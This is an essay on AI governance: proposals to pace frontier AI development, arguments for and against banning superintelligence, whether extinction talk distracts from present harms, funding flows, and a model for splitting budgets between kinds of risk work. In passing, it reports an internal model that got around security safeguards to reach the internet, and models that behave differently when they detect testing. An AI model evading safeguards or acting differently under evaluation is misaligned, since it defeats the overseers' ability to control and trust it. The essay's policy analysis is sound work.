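Amodei proposed in September that the industry slow down in three steps. First, every frontier company would accept embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democracies would agree, with their governments' help, on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China. Companies would keep training models throughout but take long enough to make them safe, and evaluators would confirm that they had.

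In November he outlined five principles for legislation covering companies at or near the frontier, which Parekh explains:

- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- A government agency, or testers with its licence, would test the models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release.
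- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successor.
- An agency would block models that passed set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei previously considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. But thresholds are harder to enforce, because an inspector can count chips, whereas judging whether a model is safe enough for its abilities takes expertise, and the model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

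The waiting period is the most original of the five. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of 14 days. During the wait, a company could use its new model for safety and security work and continue using its older models for capabilities research.

A fixed wait has more effect the faster AI improves. If a company trains a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait lengthens that cycle by at most 12 percent, and a 90-day wait by at most 75 percent. If AI shortened the cycle to 20 days, the same waits could lengthen it by up to 70 percent and 450 percent. However fast research became, a wait of w days would allow at most 365 ÷ w generations a year in which each model helped to build the next, or 26 generations with a 14-day wait, six with 60 days and four with 90. The rule would therefore limit the ever-shorter doublings that make an intelligence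 explosion possible. It would not limit how much better each generation was, and a company might evade it by describing every improvement as too small to count.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a vaguer proposal on the same day as Amodei's. They want shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with the limits rising as developers prove their safeguards. Parekh notes that they did not specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

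### Slowing down alone

AI companies could slow down without any new law, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out, and to some extent they have. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. It also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, with over 100 more to follow, according to Parekh.

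These steps require some sacrifice, since Amodei considers six weeks a long time in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he describes Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one he recommends. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, described the difference as a sign of competitive pressure. The companies can clearly do more by themselves than they did a year ago, but they have not shown that they would accept a delay long enough to lose their place in the race.

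### Antitrust and regulatory capture

A joint slowdown would be more effective, but competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Amodei asked the US government either to mediate safety talks between companies or to grant a narrow waiver for them. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it "a ruse". Chatbot subscribers sued four companies, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

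The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of what they want to do. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and Altman has said OpenAI does not need to wait for a waiver. Sharing a method for detecting deceptive models restricts nobody's output, but an agreement to release nothing new until June looks much more like a cartel. If a statute set the pace of releases, the companies would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with one another, which is a good reason to prefer legislation to a waiver.

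The companies may shape legislation to suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company wants the government to make its rivals adopt practices it already follows. He compares evaluators without government backing to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

Amodei's November principles partly address this criticism. They would give an agency power over Anthropic's own training runs, and he says that complying with the rules should not protect a company from liability. Rules that apply only near the frontier would also exempt most start-ups. But slowing the race benefits whichever company is ahead, so legislators should not rely on that company's draft.

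### Competition and cooperation with China

A slowdown that bound only American companies would shrink their lead over China. Amodei estimates that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, so a six-week delay would use up between a ninth and a quarter of it. He therefore proposes combining a slowdown with strict controls on chip exports, and negotiating with China at the same time.

He ranks the possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and agreeing to limit recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. The comparison is useful but too optimistic about verification, because satellites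 could count missile silos but can't see what a model inside a data centre is working on.

The US government has been inconsistent on international AI governance. In February its delegation to an AI summit in India promoted "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). By November it had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline is a much weaker measure than a speed limit, but it suggests that the two governments can agree on something narrow.

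### Prohibiting superintelligence

Some people want governments to forbid superintelligence rather than control the pace of its development. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The one-sentence statement left open who would decide whether its conditions had been met.

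A month later, MIRI published a detailed plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Barnett and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10^24 operations and monitored those above 10^22. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which are widely used AI chips, into a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI.

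The limit of 10^24 operations is strict. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the limit. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would need about five years to reach the limit, so the coalition could safely leave the smallest clusters alone.

Better algorithms would weaken a fixed limit on computation. Tadepalli estimates that algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, 10^24 operations would achieve as much in five years as about 10^26 do now. MIRI would therefore also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Such research is much harder to police than chips, because some of it needs only a few people and a small computer.

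The choice between pacing and prohibition depends largely on whether testers can tell in time that a model is too dangerous. If they can, capability thresholds would stop the dangerous models and let people benefit from the others. If they can't, an agency might unknowingly approve a catastrophic model, and MIRI would be right that only a ban could prevent that. But a ban would require the United States and China to accept far more intrusive inspections than either has accepted for AI so far.

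### What narrow rules need and what they miss

Even rules that apply to only half a dozen companies depend on support from many people outside them. In 2025, some members of Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Governors and campaigners from both parties objected, and the Senate rejected the plan by 99 votes to 1. Without that opposition, SB 53 might never have become enforceable.

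A regulator also needs staff who can evaluate frontier models. Karpf has repeatedly seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year, while the general pay scale for US federal employees stops at around half that. An agency without enough experts would have to rely on the companies' own tests, even if it had strong legal powers. A developer-focused strategy that includes regulation therefore has to fund some of what the broad strategy recommends, especially technical expertise in government.

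Even well-staffed regulators would miss harms that do not depend on the newest models. The state laws would not have made the US military check its old intelligence about the school in Minab, and they do not prevent a government from gradually replacing its officials with AI.

Regulators also lose much of their influence over a model once its weights are public. They could stop an American company from releasing a model that was too good at hacking and order data centres not to run it, but they could not stop a criminal from running a copy of a foreign model at home. Because open-weight models are only months behind, blocking the American model would mainly give defenders a little more time.

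## Whether concern about superintelligence crowds out other harms

Some critics think the fear of superintelligence leaves people already harmed by AI worse off. For example, rules for the newest AI models do not help a job applicant rejected by an older, biased hiring system. These critics make three claims that can be tested separately: talk of superintelligence makes the public worry less about the harm AI already does, takes money from work on that harm, and gives AI companies too much influence over policy. Any of these could be true even if superintelligence is very dangerous.

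### What the critics object to

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but objects to treating superintelligence as inevitable. It argues that once people assume superintelligence is coming, they debate how to align it and stop asking who should build which systems, and under what constraints.

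Loi and colleagues also distrust the arithmetic behind longtermism. If avoiding extinction would allow a trillion more people to live, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives on average, far more than a new hospital could. Loi and colleagues object that such probabilities are personal guesses, unlike the known odds of a coin toss, and that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights.

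This is a good objection to multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous future population. It is weaker against people who think extinction is fairly likely soon. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade above 10 percent. At 10 percent, the expected death toll among people alive today alone is about 800 million. Hubinger's figure is a guess, but so is any figure low enough to justify ignoring the danger. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was replying to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday.

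Other critics are more suspicious of motives. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, calls talk of superintelligence "a sophisticated apparatus of power". In his account, executives who warn of catastrophe while racing to build AI present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment and little regulation. Meanwhile, he argues, the public hears less about other harms, such as algorithms dictating warehouse workers' movements.

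The science writer Philip Ball made a similar complaint in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* in October 2026, just after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Ball was dismayed that journalists assumed the people who build AI must know best whether it will kill everyone. He has a point, because skill at training models does not make someone an expert on how governments and societies would respond to a dangerous one. But the fear did not begin with AI companies. Ball himself mentions earlier warnings from Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom worked for one.

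### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public concern directly in three online survey experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were 3,000 Americans in the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, that portrayed AI as a catastrophic threat. Another group read about present harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes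 were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

Reading headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. The last column gives the probability, adjusted for the number of tests, of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect.

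| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
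| Their impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only result suggesting distraction came from the second study, in which people who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. Hoes and Gilardi designed the third study partly to replicate the first two, and the drop did not reappear. The third study's figures imply a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points for the effect, which makes a drop as large as the second study's 0.42 points unlikely. Participants also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

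The experiments are good evidence of how a few headlines affect readers, but they measured opinions soon after a single exposure. They also predate the alarm that followed Coxon's resignation, so they can't show the effects of months of such coverage. Because Hoes and Gilardi chose what everyone read, they could not test whether editors who run a story about extinction drop one about discrimination. Hoes drew a suitably modest conclusion in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

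Present harms may even attract more attention than extinction does. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health problems raise concern about AI more effectively than extinction does. The study tested persuasion, not whether one concern distracts from another, but its result makes it harder to believe that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns.

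### Policymakers' agendas

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the experiments as evidence against the claim that concern about superintelligence distracts individuals from other harms. It leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation, because a survey respondent can rate every danger highly, but legislatures have limited time for hearings and agencies have limited staff. It also cites an opposing argument, by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

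O'Sullivan's evidence is about governments. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour but put its strongest requirements on developers of the largest models. Britain set up an institute focused on extreme risks. When the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias. Here an agency did choose one set of harms over another, although other British regulators still handle discrimination.

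Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, argue that politicians have kept working on present harms. President Biden's order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as the largest models. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes while vetoing the one about catastrophic risk, partly because he thought it overlooked dangers from smaller models. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so its provisions on civil rights and on the largest models lost their force together. This also fits the distraction argument poorly, because the change of government did more damage to both sets of provisions than either could have done to the other.

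The EU has acted more as the critics would predict, delaying its rules for high-risk uses of AI but not those for the most capable models. But the European Commission attributed the delay to unfinished technical standards, and businesses had lobbied for more time, neither of which has much to do with superintelligence.

Specialists do not seem preoccupied with a single danger either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three risks out of 24 that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent of experts), followed by centralised power (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent. Some experts may have left out superintelligence because they expected it after 2030.

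### Where the money goes

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Loi and colleagues complained in 2025, citing a 2023 overview, that it had directed $336 million to the field. Coefficient Giving committed more than that in August 2026 alone, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

Humanity AI is probably the largest effort devoted to AI's present effects on society. Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, set it up to support work on jobs, education, democracy and culture. The OpenAI Foundation funds work on both present effects and the risks of superintelligence.

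| Programme | Pledged or planned | Committed or awarded |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety and security | Over $1 billion in 2026 | $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | No total given | $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025, over $150 million by September 2026 |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | $8 million from its shared fund in May 2026 |
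| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes | $25 billion over an unstated period for resilience and curing disease | About $41 million in 2025 and $1 billion in the eight months to December 2026 |

These figures are easy to misread. The total in Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) includes $10 million that Humanity AI was only setting aside for a later competition. Humanity AI (2026) announced the same $10 million again in September and accepted applications until 21 October. The trade blog Granted AI says that the $500 million includes grants the ten foundations make through their own programmes, so some of it may be money they would have spent anyway.

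The OpenAI Foundation is harder to classify. It held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and its grants that year came to about 0.025 percent of its holdings. Nearly all of the grant money went to community groups. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) records $40.5 million for 208 of them in December 2025. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the foundation has since approved $1 billion and paid out several hundred million of it.

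The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports that the foundation gave another $50 million to 163 nonprofits in October 2026. That money is part of its existing promise to invest at least $1 billion within a year. The resilience grants that Zaremba described fund both alignment research and other causes. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for donors, found that the foundation had not published a list of those grants by 1 November. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell how much of the money goes to frontier safety and how much to broader work.

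Funding has grown on both sides, although it has grown much faster for frontier safety. Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving plans to commit to AI safety in 2026. But Humanity AI's first grants include $500,000 each to the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which are among the best-known organisations working on present harms. The latter was founded by Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of talk about extinction.

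Coefficient Giving has not cut funding for its other causes to make room for AI. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that its total giving rose by over 50 percent that year. It increased its 2026 allocation for the charity evaluator GiveWell's recommendations to $175 million. ASU's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving also offered $10–30 million for work on AI and global health, with particular attention to poorer countries.

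These funders give no less money to other work than they did before. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety more than doubled in 2025, though, growing faster than its total spending, so other causes received a smaller share. It is harder to test whether those causes would have received more if its leaders had never worried about superintelligence, because the donors might then have given less overall.

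Money can also attract people who would otherwise work on something else. Loi and colleagues found fewer research jobs on AI's effects on society than on catastrophic risks among vacancies at Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025. Vacancies at two companies are weak evidence, and not all new recruits to AI safety come from neighbouring subjects. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, which may draw more people away from mathematics than from research on discrimination.

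### Companies' interests

If AI companies benefit from talk of superintelligence, that is a reason to look for evidence that does not depend on them, such as METR's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face. It does not show that superintelligence is harmless, just as smoke alarm manufacturers profiting from fear of fire does not show that fire is harmless.

It is also unclear how much the companies benefit. Loi and colleagues argue that extinction is a convenient risk for them to discuss, because either AI stays under control and profits continue, or everyone dies and profits no longer matter. Their argument leaves out what governments might do in the meantime. A legislature that believes the warnings could block new models or even ban superintelligence, and either would cost the companies dearly.

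Swoboda and colleagues note that executives in dangerous industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the risks. In 2024, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety. A company that wanted the public frightened would have had little reason to do that. Still, a company may welcome vague warnings about the future and resist any rule that would bind it now. OpenAI opposed the catastrophic-risk bill that Newsom vetoed. So did Meta, whose then president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, had dismissed much of the talk about future AI as speculative. Companies can have a financial interest in playing the risks up or down, so what they do when a particular bill is up for a vote reveals more than their warnings.

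The critics' most specific evidence is about donors. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later led the Senate's AI Insight Forums with three other senators. Loi and colleagues are right to call this a channel of influence, and voters should know about it. But they do not show that Katz changed what the senators did. Only one of the nine forums focused on doomsday scenarios, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

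The people who answer the critics deserve the same scrutiny. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. That is a reason to check their examples, several of which come from 2024, but not to reject their reasoning.

### Agreeing on policy for different reasons

People who worry about superintelligence often think this concern doesn't compete with concern about other harms. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concedes that one concern sometimes distracts from another, but argues that people should generally assume accusations of distraction are false.

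Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed in *Bridging the Gap* (2021) that people focused on near-term and long-term AI problems could support the same policies without settling their disagreement. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people who disagree about principles still agree on a particular decision, as when judges reach the same verdict for different reasons.

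In 2025, groups with different concerns about AI opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99–1. Children's safety campaigners and musicians' representatives wanted to keep state protections against harmful chatbots and faked voices, while groups that feared a catastrophe wanted states to be free to regulate frontier developers. They did not have to decide whose concern was more important, because defeating the ban served them all. Agreement is easier when the aim is to stop something, and these groups might have divided if they had been asked to write a federal law together.

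Concern about superintelligence and concern about other AI harms sometimes share reasons as well. Loi and colleagues describe a chain in which human rights violations erode democracy, which makes countries less able to cooperate against existential threats. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly treats the harm from today's AI as an existential risk factor. But this argument gives a reason to prevent people's suffering only when it affects humanity's long-term future. A biased hiring decision probably doesn't, and Loi and colleagues would still want someone held accountable for it.

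Such agreements have not resolved the conflict over open-weight models. Humanity AI prioritizes proposals that use open-weight or open-source models over closed ones. Community groups can run and adapt open-weight models without depending on a large company. That independence appeals to people who fear concentrated power, but people who fear catastrophic misuse see it as the danger. A compromise might leave most models open and restrict only those with dangerous abilities, but to set that limit, the two sides would have to return to the question they had set aside of how seriously to take the danger.

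## Dividing effort when the source of the risk is uncertain

Donors, researchers and governments have to divide their money and time before anyone knows how much of the risk from AI comes from superintelligence. Philosophers have already discussed the more general choice of how to influence the distant future.

### Broad and targeted efforts

The philosopher Nick Beckstead's *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013) distinguished broad attempts to shape the far future from targeted ones. A broad attempt relies on unforeseeable benefits that spread from an ordinary improvement, such as better education for talented children. A targeted attempt aims at a specific effect, such as stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth. Most projects lie somewhere between these extremes. In a talk two months later, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*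 (2013), Beckstead described the choice as one between addressing particular pivotal challenges and improving humanity's capacity to handle many possible ones.

The developer-focused strategy is targeted in this sense, but the broad governance strategy is only partly targeted. Cleaner indoor air is aimed at pandemics, while technical expertise in government could help with problems nobody has thought of yet. The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a reference entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, separates two things people mean by "broad", the number of routes by which a project could work and the number of steps along each route. Promoting peace could reduce existential risk by many routes, each with many steps, whereas giving out bed nets saves lives by one short route.

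The usual argument for breadth is historical. Beckstead imagined someone in 1500 who read about a telephone in a novel and wanted people in the future to communicate that well. Designing telephones would have been useless, but teaching, or defending science against its political and religious enemies, might have helped. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined an Englishman of the same period who feared the end of the world and spent his life studying the Devil because of it. He would have done more good by contributing to science and economic growth, which eventually produced vaccines and rockets.

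These thought experiments don't show how real projects turned out, and the growth in Branwen's example also produced nuclear weapons. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Christian Tarsney found it unclear whether faster economic growth raises or lowers existential risk. They were more confident that better education, better forecasting and better decisions by powerful institutions would lower it, though they were unsure by how much.

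Ord objects that comparisons with earlier centuries are misleading, because most of today's existential risk comes from technologies developed since the mid-20th century. Someone in 1500 had nothing comparable to work on, whereas someone in 2026 can name the companies that train the most capable AI models and test what those models do. The objection is convincing for dangers that researchers can already study, but less so for dangers that might arise decades from now from systems nobody has designed.

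Ord also points out that broad efforts receive tens of thousands of times as much money as narrow ones. How much this matters depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks.

### A model for dividing a budget

Let S be the risk of existential catastrophe from superintelligence and B the risk from structural causes, both in percentage points. Let a be the effectiveness of developer-focused work against S, and b the effectiveness of broad work against B. An effectiveness of 1 means that 1 percent more work removes about 1 percent of the risk it addresses, while at 0.5 the same increase removes about half a percent.

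Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of spending reduces the risk by the same amount and the tenth million achieves much less than the first. If a funder spends a share x of the budget on developers and the rest on broad governance, the benefit is, apart from a constant,

Sa ln(x) + Bb ln(1 − x).

At the best split, moving a little money in either direction gains nothing. This happens when Sa/x equals Bb/(1 − x), which gives

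x = Sa / (Sa + Bb).

With S = 6, B = 4, a = 1 and b = 0.5, the best share for developers is 6/(6 + 2), or 75 percent. This is higher than the 60 percent of the risk that comes from superintelligence, because this funder expects developer-focused work to be twice as effective. With S = 3 and B = 7, the share falls to 3/(3 + 3.5), or about 46 percent.

Broad work may also reduce the risk from superintelligence. Officials who understand AI can write better rules for its developers, and secure computer networks are harder for a misaligned system to seize. If broad work has an effectiveness of 0.25 against S, it gains another 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 in the formula, and the developers' share in the first case falls from 75 to about 63 percent.

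All these inputs are invented, and the model holds only for small changes. In the first case, doubling developer-focused work would remove 6 × ln 2, or about 4.2 points of risk. By the same formula, doubling it again would remove another 4.2, although fewer than 2 would remain. Greaves and Tarsney describe a similar limit in the standard argument for reducing existential risk. That argument relies on an estimate of what slightly more money would achieve today, which does not show how fast the benefit would decline if the world spent, for example, 2 percent of its economic output on the problem.

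A funder who finds both sets of beliefs equally plausible can average each side of the formula across them, which gives 4.5 for developers and 2.75 for broad work. The best share for developers is then about 62 percent. Assuming returns stay logarithmic over the whole range, choosing 62 percent would be equivalent to losing about 4 percent of the budget if the first set of beliefs is exactly right, and 5 percent if the second is. Extreme splits can lose more. Giving developers 95 percent, for example, would be equivalent to losing a fifth of the budget if the first set is right.

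The formula always allocates something to both sides. This follows from the logarithm, which makes the first unit of spending on each side infinitely valuable, so it isn't independent evidence for a mixed portfolio.

Some researchers doubt that anyone should put a single number on S or B. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness. It gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. A person would know only that the chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and could be as high as 4 in 6. A funder could similarly say that superintelligence accounts for between three and six of ten points of risk, and conclude only that the best share lies between 46 and 75 percent.

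### What other people already fund

A funder usually adds to what others have already spent. With logarithmic returns, the next unit spent on developers is worth Sa divided by everything already spent on them, and the next unit spent on broad work is worth Bb divided by everything already spent on it. Suppose that others have spent 300 units on developers and 100 on broad governance. The next unit is then worth the same in either area, because 6/300 equals 2/100. If others have instead spent 300 and 500, the next unit is worth five times more on developers. A new donor should then give only to developer-focused work until total spending on it, including what others have spent, reaches 1,500 units.

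| Beliefs | Others have spent 300 on developers and 100 on broad work | Others have spent 300 on developers and 500 on broad work |
|---|---|---|
| S = 6, B = 4 | Equal value | Developers worth 5 times more |
| S = 3, B = 7 | Broad work worth 3.5 times more | Developers worth 1.4 times more |

The most surprising result is in the bottom right cell, where a donor who attributes 70 percent of the risk to structural causes should still fund developer-focused work if other people have put enough into broad governance.

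It is hard to decide what counts as existing spending. If all the spending Ord classes as broad were interchangeable, the next dollar for targeted work could be tens of thousands of times as valuable as the next dollar for broad work. But a school's budget does very little to prepare officials for an AI emergency, so a donor considering a programme to train those officials should compare it with similar programmes, which have far less money than schools do. Funding for AI safety has also grown several times over in the last few years, so any older ratio of broad to targeted spending is out of date.

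Money may not be the scarce resource either. A larger grant to METR, for example, would not have made Anthropic publish the evidence it redacted.

### Permanent catastrophe or all serious harm

So far, S and B have included only existential catastrophes. Someone who cares only about these would keep the 75 percent share in the first case. Someone who cares about all serious harm would add disasters from which humanity could recover. Suppose the chance of such a disaster is 5 percent from superintelligence and 30 percent from structural causes, and this person considers it a fifth as bad as an existential catastrophe. That adds 1 point to S and 6 to B, and the developers' share falls to 7/(7 + 5), or about 58 percent.

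Greaves and Tarsney explain why some people give recoverable disasters almost no weight. A typical low estimate of the number of future lives is 10^16, nearly all of them more than a century away. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, and its effect would never fade, whereas the effects of most other events become harder to predict further into the future. On this view, a recoverable disaster matters mainly as a risk factor for a permanent one.

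Caring about the distant future doesn't always favour targeted work, however. Beckstead also wanted to encourage smaller "trajectory changes", lasting improvements in areas such as values, customs and political systems. The US Constitution is an example, since it still shapes government policy and could easily have been different. People can seldom tell in advance which changes will last, so Beckstead thought the most promising methods might be very indirect, such as improving education or science. Two people who care equally about future generations could therefore divide their effort differently between targeted and broad work.

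Counting lesser harms may also change less than it seems to. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert saw a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median estimate for an AI catastrophe that killed over 10 percent of humanity by 2050 was 1 percent if AI progressed slowly and 5 percent if it progressed rapidly.

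A 1 percent chance of 800 million deaths amounts to 8 million deaths on average, while a 62 percent chance of 50 deaths amounts to 31. The smaller events could be far worse than the 50-death minimum, and there could be many of them, but the largest disasters would probably still account for most of the expected deaths. The case for broad work is stronger if someone also cares about rights and fairness, or thinks broad work helps prevent the largest disasters.

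Dafoe suggested that people who worry most about extinction tend to favour the superintelligence perspective, probably because it offers the most novel, concrete and immediate accounts of how humans could lose all power. That may explain what people pay attention to, but it isn't evidence that superintelligence poses the greater risk. A slow slide from surveillance into permanent tyranny is harder to picture than a machine seizing control, but might be just as likely. A funder could correct for this by describing the structural scenarios in equal detail before choosing B, though detail tends to make any story seem more probable than it is.

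### How soon superintelligence might arrive

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive affect the split because institutions change slowly. If superintelligence is four years away, broad work has little time to take effect, and a funder might lower b from 0.5 to 0.25, which would raise the developers' share in the first case to 86 percent. With 14 years, b might be 0.75 and the share 67 percent.

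Some people argue for giving short timelines more weight than their probability alone would justify. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, uses "leverage" to mean the impact a strategy would have if a particular timeline were correct. Proponents say short timelines offer more leverage because fewer people would have worked on the problem by the time AI arrived, and because the risk of an AI takeover would be higher.

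The first reason follows from diminishing returns. Suppose people put 1,000 units of effort into safety before superintelligence if it comes early, and 4,000 if it comes late. With logarithmic returns, an extra unit achieves four times as much in the early case. *How much to optimize for the short timelines scenario* notes that the argument fails if returns do not diminish. They might not if, for example, each discovery about alignment made the next one easier.

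*Timelines to what* treats work as three times as valuable if transformative AI arrives before 2029 as if it arrives between 2029 and 2036, and a third as valuable if it arrives later still. Suppose someone gives these periods probabilities of 15, 45 and 40 percent. After the adjustment, the earliest period gets about 44 percent of the weight in the decision, and the latest only 13 percent. Multipliers this large would dominate most plans, yet very little evidence supports them. They come from a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question, and the essay describes them as possibly "totally wrong".

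MacAskill and Taylor consider both reasons important but think people have overlooked major points on the other side. One is the expected value of the future, since preventing a takeover achieves more if the surviving world is a good one. A longer timeline could give people more time to deal with dangers such as coups.

Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, recommended a portfolio that covers the whole range of plausible dates, because work that builds up slowly may have the most leverage if transformative AI arrives late. According to the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18*, he gave an 80 percent chance to its arriving in 3 to 100 years. In August he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that his median was 2038, but he could not rule out AI capable of taking over the world within nine months. He also warned that uncertainty does not entitle people to plan around whichever date suits them best.

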